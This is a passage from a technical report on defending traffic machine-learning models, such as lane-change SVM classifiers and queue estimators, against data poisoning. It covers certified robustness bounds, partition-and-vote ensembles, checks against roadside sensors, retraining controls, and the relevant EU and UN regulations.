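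change in weights ≤ 2*mCR*

If both standardised features lie within three standard deviations of their means, *R* is √(9 + 9 + 1), or 4.4, and the bound for four records is about 35*C*. With *C* at 1, that is more than twice the length of the clean weight vector, so the bound rules out almost nothing. If the clean weights stayed the same, the bound would exclude equal weights only for *C* below about 0.12, but lowering *C* that far might well change the clean weights.

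A standard SVM does not penalize the offset, so its boundary can jump even when the weights change smoothly. A Lipschitz bound on the weights therefore does little to constrain the speed at which the classifier starts to predict a lane change.

### Bounding the loss after outlier removal

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang bound the average loss of an SVM whose operator removes outliers before training. The attacker may add εn records to n clean ones and give them any labels, but each added record must pass the outlier filter.

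For any fixed set of weights θ, the worst the attacker can do is put all the planted records where the loss is highest. This gives

U(θ) = average loss on clean data + ε × highest loss that passes the filter

Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the poisoned data, and that loss can't exceed U(θ) for any θ. The planted records' loss is never negative, so the loss on the clean data can't exceed U(θ) either. An algorithm then searches for the θ that gives the lowest bound by repeatedly finding the most damaging permitted record and adjusting the weights to reduce the damage. The records it finds also form an attack, and if that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is tight.

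In the one-feature example with many clean records, the clean weights have no loss on the clean data. If the attacker can plant "no change" records at up to 1.5 m/s, the highest loss is 4.33. With ε at 3%, the average loss on the clean data stays below about 0.13, and since each error costs at least 1, the error rate stays below 13%. Suppose a fixed filter admits "no change" records only up to 0.6 m/s and "change" records only from 0.4 m/s. The highest loss is then 1.33 and the limit on the error rate falls to 4%. (Both figures leave out the penalty on the weights, which matters little with so many records.)

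The guarantee for new data depends on two assumptions. The dataset must be large enough that the average loss on new vehicles is close to the average loss on the clean training data. The filter must also remove so little clean data that the removal barely changes the model. A filter that discards the genuine lane changes nearest the boundary violates the second assumption.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that, with a fixed filter based on the true class centres, the error stays within 7% for the digits 1 and 7 and 10% for the Dogfish images, even with 30% poison. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. On film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter. When the filter had to estimate the centres from poisoned data, they could certify the two image datasets against up to 5% poison, but not against 30%.

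Calculating the bound requires clean data, so they present it as a way to assess defences at the design stage. A road operator could use it to compare filters on carefully checked trajectories, but the result would not certify a classifier trained later on unchecked data.

### Training on separate parts and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a guarantee for single predictions without assuming that the poisoned records look unusual. Their method has three steps:

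1. Assign each record to one of several parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that record.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let the models vote on each new case.

Suppose 25 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 19 to 6 that a vehicle is changing lanes. An attacker who corrupts six parts can change at most six of the 19 votes, which leaves the result at 13 to 12. Overturning the prediction takes at least seven corrupted parts. In general, a prediction holds if the number of corrupted parts is no more than half the lead, rounded down, or one fewer if the lead is even and a tie would go to the other class.

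The assignment rule matters because the proof assumes that a planted record can't affect which part other records go into. If an engineer sorted the records by speed and cut the list into 25 equal parts, one planted record could shift others across the cuts and change many parts at once.

If the rule that assigns records to parts depends on their features, altering one record can move it from one part to another and so corrupt both. A certificate against six corrupted parts may therefore not cover six altered records. Under such a rule, the four records altered in the lane-change attack could affect eight parts, enough to overturn a vote of 19 to 6.

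Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted images on the MNIST digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images. Label flips are easier to resist, because every model can learn features from all the images and uses only the labels from its own part of the training data. With the training data split into 1,000 parts, the method certified correct predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flips.

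Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger guarantee but leaves each model with less data. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, show that this can sharply reduce accuracy when labels are scarce. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven subject classes, splitting the labels into 281 parts left an average of four labels per part. Even with 80 parts, accuracy without any attack was close to 40%, compared with 79% for one model trained on all the labels. They recovered most of the loss by generating extra labels for each part from its own data.

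Other versions divide the data differently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each record in several parts, so the proof must count every part that a poisoned record reaches. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes bagging, which trains models on random subsets and gives guarantees that hold with a certain probability. It notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't work on models trained on clean data.

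*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if each part uses the learner that needs the least data. The result depends on an unproved conjecture, but it suggests that a simple classifier may be a good choice for each part.

### Certificates that use the structure of an SVM

Voting treats each model as a black box and assumes that one poisoned record can reverse its vote. Sabanayagam and colleagues make a more precise calculation, using an SVM's optimality conditions to find the worst possible set of label flips. For each record, one yes-or-no variable represents whether the label is +1 or −1, and two more represent whether the dual weight is zero, at the cap or in between. This makes the search a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas and some whole-number variables.

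The result is exact for an SVM with any kernel, so if the solver finds no set of label flips that changes a prediction, none exists. The paper mainly applies the method to neural networks, because training a very wide network with the hinge loss is equivalent to training an SVM with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

The paper gives two kinds of certificate. The first treats each prediction separately and lets the attacker choose different flips for each. The second, a collective certificate, requires a single set of flips for the whole test set, which is more realistic because an operator normally trains the classifier once. The table shows collective results for a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 training labels. The graph network uses the links between papers, while the plain network uses only each paper's own features.

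| Labels flipped | Share of 20 labels | Predictions certified, graph network (%) | Predictions certified, plain network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 86.4 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 55.6 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 15% | 46.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 43.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 | 30% | 41.6 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 50% | 8.4 | 17.2 |

With four flips, the separate certificates guaranteed none of the graph networks' predictions. The difference is how much an attacker loses by having to use the same poisoned data against every case. Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain why the certified share hardly falls between three and six flips.

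For lane-change detection, a single percentage of certified predictions could be misleading. If 98% of vehicles keep their lane, a classifier could have 98% of its predictions certified without a guarantee for any lane change. An operator would need separate percentages for lane changes and lane keeping.

The collective certificate is also far too slow to compute for thousands of lane-change records. With 20 training labels and 50 test cases, it took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

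The attack on the lane-change classifier altered features and left the labels unchanged. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) addresses this kind of attack, again through SVMs. It assumes that the attacker controls a share of the records and can move each one's features by a limited distance, while other records are known to be clean. Changing the features alters the similarities between records, so the method replaces each similarity with an upper and a lower limit. Predictions certified this way are safe from the assumed attacker, but the limits make the test cautious, so some predictions that fail it may also be safe.

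*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) argues that certificates based on the neural tangent kernel are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and offers exact certificates for standard training procedures under a broader range of attacks. The objection doesn't apply to an ordinary SVM, because its label-flip certificate doesn't need the infinite-width approximation.

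### A fast certificate for small C

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, avoid the slow search by making *C* very small. Write *Q*ᵢⱼ for the similarity of records *i* and *j*. They prove that if

the largest row total Σⱼ |*Q*ᵢⱼ| ≤ 1/*C*

then every dual weight equals *C*, whatever the labels. A vehicle's class then depends only on the sign of Σ yᵢ*Q*ₜᵢ, where *Q*ₜᵢ is its similarity to training record *i*. Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term, so the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels with the largest helpful terms first. Counting how many flips it takes to reverse the total gives the exact certificate, and the main work is sorting a list.

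If the four speeds in the one-feature example are measured from their mean of 0.525 m/s and the offset is left out, as the theorem requires, the boundary is fixed at 0.525 m/s and the condition holds for any *C* up to 1.4. Before multiplying by *C*, the four records contribute 0.425, 0.325, 0.275 and 0.475 to the weight, for a total of 1.5. Flipping the label with the largest contribution reduces the total to 0.55, so no prediction changes. Flipping the two largest reduces it to −0.3 and reverses every prediction. Each prediction is therefore certified against one flip but not two. In the ordinary SVM, a single flip made the classifier predict "no change" for every vehicle.

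Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a single SVM to certify that some correct predictions on CIFAR-10 would not change even if up to 1,000 training labels, 2% of the total, were flipped. Levine and Feizi's method had certified no predictions beyond 500 flips. The SVM's accuracy remained competitive at the small values of the regularization parameter *C* used for these results.

Combining such certificates with voting gives a stronger guarantee than treating each model as a black box. If each of the 19 models in the majority needs at least three flips to change its vote, overturning a 19-to-6 result takes at least 7 × 3 = 21 flips, so the certificate covers 20 flips instead of six. Dividing the data further can weaken the guarantee when the individual models are already robust. In tests with a related method, kernel regression, splitting the data into ten parts protected the median correctly classified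 CIFAR-10 image against 219 flips, while 1,000 parts protected it against 173. On MNIST, the number fell from 356 flips with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200.

The small-*C* condition would produce a very different lane-change classifier from the one Wang and colleagues attacked. Their classifier had a very narrow margin, but this condition keeps every training score between −1 and +1, so all the records fall inside the margin or on its edge. With *C* this small, the imbalance between lane keeping and lane changes also becomes a serious problem unless the operator balances the classes before training.

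### Counting vehicles instead of records

The experiments behind these certificates mostly measure an attack by the number of images or labels corrupted. Lane-change data are different because one vehicle supplies many similar records. At ten records per second, a budget of 392 flips, which sounds generous for CIFAR-10, would cover less than 40 seconds of one car's recorded driving.

If an engineer assigned records to 25 parts at random, a single car could easily have records in all of them, and a certificate against six corrupted parts would not protect against it. The engineer should instead assign all of a vehicle's records to the same part, using an identifier that the attacker can't change. An attacker would then need at least six vehicles to corrupt six parts, and the four records in the lane-change attack could affect at most four parts.

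The theorem of Gosch, Chen and colleagues supports this approach, although they don't discuss traffic. It allows records to depend on one another, provided that each item's assignment to a part doesn't depend on other items the attacker might alter. It also requires counting how many parts one altered item can affect. For lane changes, that number may be more than one, because a false position also changes the headway of the car behind. If a vehicle and its followers can affect three parts, a margin of six parts covers only two malicious vehicles. Grouping vehicles by recording period would keep most neighbours in the same part.

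Shared preprocessing can also break the guarantee. If an engineer standardises the features using the mean and spread of the whole dataset, one extreme record changes the inputs to all 25 models. The engineer must either scale each part separately or use fixed values from trusted data. The same applies to filters and to the choice of *C*.

A two-feature SVM should still work well when trained on separate parts of the data. Splitting the Interstate 80 dataset of 5,295 examples among 25 models would give each about 212 examples, including 65 lane changes, to fit two weights and an offset. The models would probably agree on obvious cases. But early detection depends on cars that have only just begun to drift, and the models might split 13 to 12 on such a car, which would leave that prediction with no protection against poisoning.

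When companies supply the data, it may be best to split the training set by supplier. Five suppliers would give five separately trained models, and if all five agreed, corrupting two suppliers' data could not change the majority vote. This works only if each supplier provides examples of both classes. In the truck-and-car study, a model trained on one logistics company's records would have had no examples of cars.

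## Checking traffic data against trusted sources

To check whether a plausible record matches what happened on the road, an operator needs a second measurement from a source the attacker doesn't control. Filters and robust training methods can't make this check because they use only the data the operator has collected.

### Authentic, intact and true

Data are authentic if they come from the sender they name, intact if nobody has altered them since, and true if they match conditions on the road. Connected vehicles have good protection for authenticity and integrity. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes how North America's Security Credential Management System gives each enrolled vehicle a set of short-lived certificates, and how the vehicle signs every safety message it broadcasts. Outsiders can't produce a valid signature, an altered message fails the signature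 check, and timestamps expose replayed messages. But the vehicle signs whatever its software puts in the message, including a false position.

Suppose a car sends ten signed messages that falsely report a one-second sideways drift within its lane, peaking at 0.6 m/s. The owner may have modified the software, or someone nearby may be broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals. The messages pass every cryptographic check because the certificate is current, the signatures are correct and the timestamps are fresh, so the receiving server stores the trajectory. The labelling software records "no change" because the lane number never changes. If an engineer adds this record to the four clean ones in the one-feature example, the boundary rises from 0.5 to 0.7 m/s when *C* is at least 50.

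*A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) describes insiders as authorised participants who attack a network, and notes that cryptography alone cannot stop them. Engineers have therefore added a separate layer to deal with false content. The industry association 5GAA, in its *White Paper on Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), defines misbehaviour as sending incorrect data, whether deliberately or by accident. The European standards body ETSI specifies how trusted vehicles and roadside stations report misbehaviour to a central authority in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026). The authority can then begin revoking the offending vehicle's certificate. Revocation keeps out the vehicle's later messages but does not remove earlier ones from training sets.

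An operator can detect tampering with stored files by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, as soon as the data arrive and again before training. If the attacker can't access the stored hash, comparing the two reveals any alteration, however small. This check would be enough if the lane-change attacker tampered with stored files, but self-reported positions may be false before they arrive, so they also need to be checked for accuracy.

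### A second estimate of the queue

Wang built such a test for the queue model he had attacked. The vehicles' travel times arrive wirelessly. Loop detectors, which are wire coils under the road surface, send their data by cable, as does the signal controller. Wang assumes that attackers can't alter either source. His defence has five steps:

1. Estimate the queue in each signal cycle from the loop and signal data. Cars in a queue spend longer over the detector, and changes in this time and in the gaps between cars show how the queue grew and cleared.
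2. Estimate the same queue from the reported travel times and take the difference.
3. Give an isolation forest the differences for this cycle and the two before it, since random errors seldom cause several large disagreements in a row.
4. If the forest raises an alarm, replace the travel-time estimate with the loop estimate.
5. Look for the vehicles responsible. Fit lines to random subsets of the reported delays, keep the line whose queue comes closest to the loop estimate, and tag vehicles that lie far from it.

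Wang tested this in the traffic simulator SUMO, at one intersection with fixed signal timing. He attacked randomly chosen cycles, and the simulator supplied the true queue lengths.

The detector found only 60% of the attacked cycles, and 58% of its alarms were correct. Correction reduced the average error in queue length from 18% to 14%. The fifth step tagged only 21% of the poisoned vehicles, and about two-thirds of the vehicles it tagged were not poisoned. When the travel times had more measurement noise, the detector found 41% of the attacked cycles, and correction reduced the error only from 28% to 25%.

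Wang attributes the poor tagging to the small size of the changes and the small number of poisoned vehicles. Tagging is also difficult because different delay lines can produce the same queue length. For example, the lines 20 − 0.5t and 24 − 0.6t both reach zero at 40 seconds. A subset full of poisoned vehicles can therefore match the loop estimate exactly.

One of the sensitivity tests is also hard to explain. An isolation forest has a setting for the expected share of anomalies, and raising it should produce more alarms. But when Wang raised it from 0.1 to 0.2 in the queue test, the share of attacked cycles detected fell from 60% to 46%. In his tests on counterfeit satellite positions, raising the setting increased detection, so the two queue results may have been switched.

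### The comparison with robust regression

Wang compared this defence with three methods that try to fit a good line to the poisoned travel times alone:

- Huber regression penalises small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, which weakens the pull of outliers.
- RANSAC fits lines to random subsets and looks for one that most of the records agree with.
- TRIM fits a line, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the line to those, and repeats.

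He averaged the results over more than a hundred signal cycles and let the attack run for 10 to 110 steps, each adding a little more false data. With the infrastructure check, the error grew from 4.5% to 7%. Huber regression and TRIM gave no protection at 10 or 30 steps, when the altered records still looked ordinary. Beyond 50 steps they reduced the error considerably. RANSAC hardly helped at all. (These errors are lower than the 14% reported earlier partly because Wang measured them against the estimate from clean travel times, and the 14% against the simulator's true queue.)

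The infrastructure check had an advantage here because it was the only method with a second source of data. A harder test would have compared it with using the loop estimate in every cycle and ignoring the travel times, but Wang doesn't report this comparison. In the simulation, the loop estimate was very close to the true queue, and an attack on travel times can't affect it. An operator whose loops are good enough to correct the estimate has little need of phone data at that intersection. The defence would be more useful if it identified dishonest vehicles, so that operators could distrust them at places without loops, but identifying them was its weakest part.

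The attacker in these tests also did not try to evade the check. An attacker who knew about the check could keep the false queue small enough that the two sources disagreed no more than they normally do, in which case the check would limit the error but not remove it.

### Later results

An extended abstract by Wang, Wang and Ban (2024), *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reports much better results and adds a test with simulated attacks on real trajectories from NGSIM.

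| | 2023, simulated traffic | 2024, simulated traffic | 2024, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked cycles detected | 60% | 96% | 95% |
| Alarms that were correct | 58% | 96% | 91% |
| Queue error before correction | 18% | 26% | 54% |
| Queue error after correction | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| Poisoned vehicles tagged | 21% | 92% | 74% |
| Tagged vehicles that were poisoned | 32% | 97% | 89% |

The abstract leaves the detector's details to a full paper, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. It may be partly because the attacks did more damage, which makes them easier to notice. The abstract also gives an F1 score of 0.87 for tagging in real traffic, but the two percentages in the table imply 0.81. Checking the same vehicles at a second intersection raised the share of poisoned vehicles tagged by about 30%, which supports the idea of following suspicious vehicles from place to place.

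*V2I Defense* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that checks individual vehicles instead of a queue estimate. It compares the positions that connected vehicles report to a traffic signal with what roadside sensors detect. Traffic cameras are effective to about 100 metres, but vehicle radio typically reaches more than 300, so the detector uses models of how drivers follow one another to estimate where vehicles beyond the cameras should be. It then runs the signal-control program with and without each suspicious vehicle to test whether that vehicle's report causes the delay an attacker would want. In simulation, it caught at least 95% of two kinds of congestion attack, with false alarms below 7%.

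### What a lane-change check would need

Both defences protect live traffic-signal decisions. For a lane-change classifier, the operator would have to decide what to compare, then check the stored records before training.

The label is the easiest part of a report to confirm. A roadside camera or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can show whether a car crossed the line. The operator has to match each report to the right car, which requires accurate clocks. At 30 m/s, a clock error of half a second shifts a car's apparent position by 15 metres, far enough in dense traffic to confuse it with its neighbour. A car at that speed crosses a camera's 100-metre field of view in 3.3 seconds, less than the four seconds a typical lane change might take, so the site would need several overlapping sensors.

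The attack simulated by Wang and colleagues altered only the features, so checking the labels would not have caught it. The sensors would have to measure the features too. Even when lateral speed is calculated from positions a full second apart, position errors of 0.1 metres produce a speed error of about 0.14 m/s. That is nearly as large as the 0.15 m/s change that lowered the boundary in the one-feature example. Averaging 25 independent comparisons for the same car would reduce the error to about 0.03 m/s, which is small enough to detect a car that always exaggerated its lateral speed by 0.15 m/s, but this would not catch a car that falsified a single lane change.

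Wang, Hong and Ban's *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* proposes another option, which is to use roadside radio units against counterfeit satellite signals. Wang's dissertation tests the method on real trajectories. The method detected every position falsified by a constant offset but only 67% of those falsified by a gradual drift. After correction, the average location error was 0.17 metres, compared with 1.2 to 2.5 metres for two older methods. An error of 0.17 metres is small enough to tell which lane a car is in, but too large to verify the car's lateral speed over a tenth of a second.

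Checking a sample of records works well against large attacks but badly against small ones. For example, an operator might verify a random 5% of the 5,295 examples in the Interstate 80 dataset. If an attacker has altered 3% of the records, the sample is almost certain to include some of them. If the attacker has altered only four records, the chance of including at least one is 19%. To raise that chance to 95%, the operator would have to verify more than half the dataset, and the sensors would still have to detect the alteration.

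A closer equivalent of the queue defence would compare two SVMs, one trained on all the records and the other only on those the sensors have confirmed. The operator would check how often the two classify the same vehicles differently. This could reveal a shifted boundary without finding the records that shifted it. The confirmed records must come from similar roads, or the results will differ even without poisoning. If the confirmed records are enough to train a trustworthy model, the operator could simply use that model and wouldn't need outside data. A few hundred confirmed examples may well be enough for a classifier with two features. The comparison makes more sense for predictors with dozens of features, which need more examples than a few camera sites can supply.

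Any such check misses what happens away from the sensors, and cameras can also miss cars hidden behind trucks. An attacker who knows where the sensors are can send false data only from other places, so portable sensors that move unpredictably would help. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (2024) studies the related problem of how to distribute limited sensing to detect poisoned traffic data.

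Accurate records can also do harm. A driver can repeatedly drift sideways at 0.6 m/s without leaving the lane, and a company can supply only the accurate records that shift the classifier's boundary the way it wants. Camera footage would match all of these records, so the operator can detect the problem only by checking whether they are representative of traffic as a whole.

### When the roadside equipment is compromised

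Wang's defence depends on the loops being safe. *IPEK* (2026), a system for judging which vehicles to trust, likewise depends on roadside radio units being safe. The attacker who held Washington's traffic cameras to ransom showed that roadside equipment can be compromised. gHale reports in *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (2026) that researchers in Georgia are studying the security of networked cameras, sensors, message boards and the controllers that operate gates on reversible lanes, and that the state network also connects to city and county systems. Burying a cable under the road does little to protect its data if they pass through a server that an attacker can reach.

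Wang acknowledges that roadside infrastructure is open to attack and recommends encrypting its data and verifying the sender. These measures protect the data from forgery and alteration in transit, but a compromised sensor will still send false readings over a secure channel.

A compromised reference can make matters worse. Suppose unaltered travel times correctly give a queue of 40 metres, but an attacker alters the loop data to give 60. Because the estimates disagree, the defence replaces the correct one with the false one, and may then tag honest vehicles as poisoned. The 2024 abstract suggests combining the two estimates, weighted by reliability, which would reduce this error but not eliminate it.

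The best answer to the objection is that an attacker now has to break into two systems and make their false data agree. That is harder only if the systems are separate. If the same administrator account opens both databases, one stolen password gives access to both. Using several sensors does not guarantee protection either. Wang cites an attack by Shen and colleagues that succeeded more than 90% of the time against production-grade driving software, even though the software combined satellite positions with data from other sensors. The attackers falsified only the satellite signals and exploited the way the software merged its sources.

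If two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third independent source can help identify which. A traffic signal has to act within seconds, so some automatic correction may be unavoidable. Training can wait, so an operator who finds a disagreement can keep the records out of the training set until someone has investigated.

### Controls around retraining

An operator can also limit the damage by controlling how records enter the training set and how new models enter service. These are ordinary data management controls, and the argument for them relies more on reasoning than on experiments with poisoned traffic models.

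The most useful safeguard is probably a record of who supplied each example, from which device and when, and which version of the labelling software processed it. If a supplier or vehicle turns out to have provided poisoned data, the operator can remove everything from that source and retrain the model. Privacy protections make this difficult because connected vehicles regularly change their certificates to prevent tracking, so a single car can look like many. The operator may need the certificate authority to group records by vehicle without revealing whose vehicle it is.

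The same grouping can be used to limit each supplier's share of the data. A 1% cap on the Interstate 80 dataset would allow each vehicle at most 52 records. According to the bound proved by Suya and colleagues, this would limit how far one malicious supplier could raise the average error, but it wouldn't prevent an attack that needs only four records.

A protected validation set consists of records that the operator collects and labels separately, never uses for training, and lets very few people change. It needs enough lane changes to reveal a drop in the classifier's detection rate. If the classifier normally detects 93% of lane changes, the standard error of that rate is 2.6 percentage points for a set with 100 lane changes, so a 10-point drop would be clear but a 2-point drop would not. With 1,000 lane changes, the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

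Before a retrained model goes into service, a reviewer should compare it with the current one on this set and, for a linear SVM, also check the weights. The lane-change attack made the weights equal, which would stand out even if accuracy had not changed. An attacker could spread the shift over many rounds of retraining, so the reviewer should also compare each new model with an old reference model.

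Finally, the operator should keep earlier models, along with the data and settings that produced them, so it can restore one quickly. The archive has to go back further than the operator expects an attack to stay hidden, because restoring last month's model doesn't help if the poisoning began the month before.

### What the rules require

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which it calls data poisoning. Article 10 requires suitable data governance for these systems, including how the data were collected and where they came from. Neither article prescribes a method, so the check against loop detectors and the controls on retraining are possible ways to comply.

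Whether these duties apply to a traffic model depends on its purpose. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Annex III of the Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, narrowed what counts as a safety component. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or better performance.

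A classifier would probably qualify if it triggers warnings about dangerous weaving, but not if it only counts lane changes for planners. A queue model that adjusts signals only to reduce delay might not qualify either, even though delay is the harm Wang and colleagues measured. Its operator would still have to consider whether a failure could endanger people, because the Act's original definition also covered that case.

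The Act lists motor-vehicle law in Section B of Annex I and, as amended, applies only a few of its articles to AI in products under that section. Article 15, which contains the rule on data poisoning, is not one of them, so a carmaker's lane-change predictor is not directly subject to that rule. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts further rules under vehicle law.

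The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under Annex I to 2 August 2028 (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so road operators do not yet have an official standard for resisting poisoned data.

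Carmakers have to follow UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, including those from suppliers, and show the approval authority how it has dealt with them. The regulation lists false messages and Sybil attacks as threats. One listed countermeasure is for the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, but a false trajectory with a valid signature would pass that check. The regulation does not list poisoned training data as a threat, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. It covers only vehicles, so it places no duty on a city that trains a queue model.

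ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives voluntary guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it specify what a dataset must contain, check that it does, and maintain it throughout the system's life, as part of a documented argument that the AI is safe. The guidance mainly covers errors and gaps that arise without an attacker, and leaves deliberate attacks largely to cybersecurity standards such as ISO/SAE 21434. A carmaker that followed it would have good documentation of its training data, which would help to trace poisoned data once somebody suspected it.
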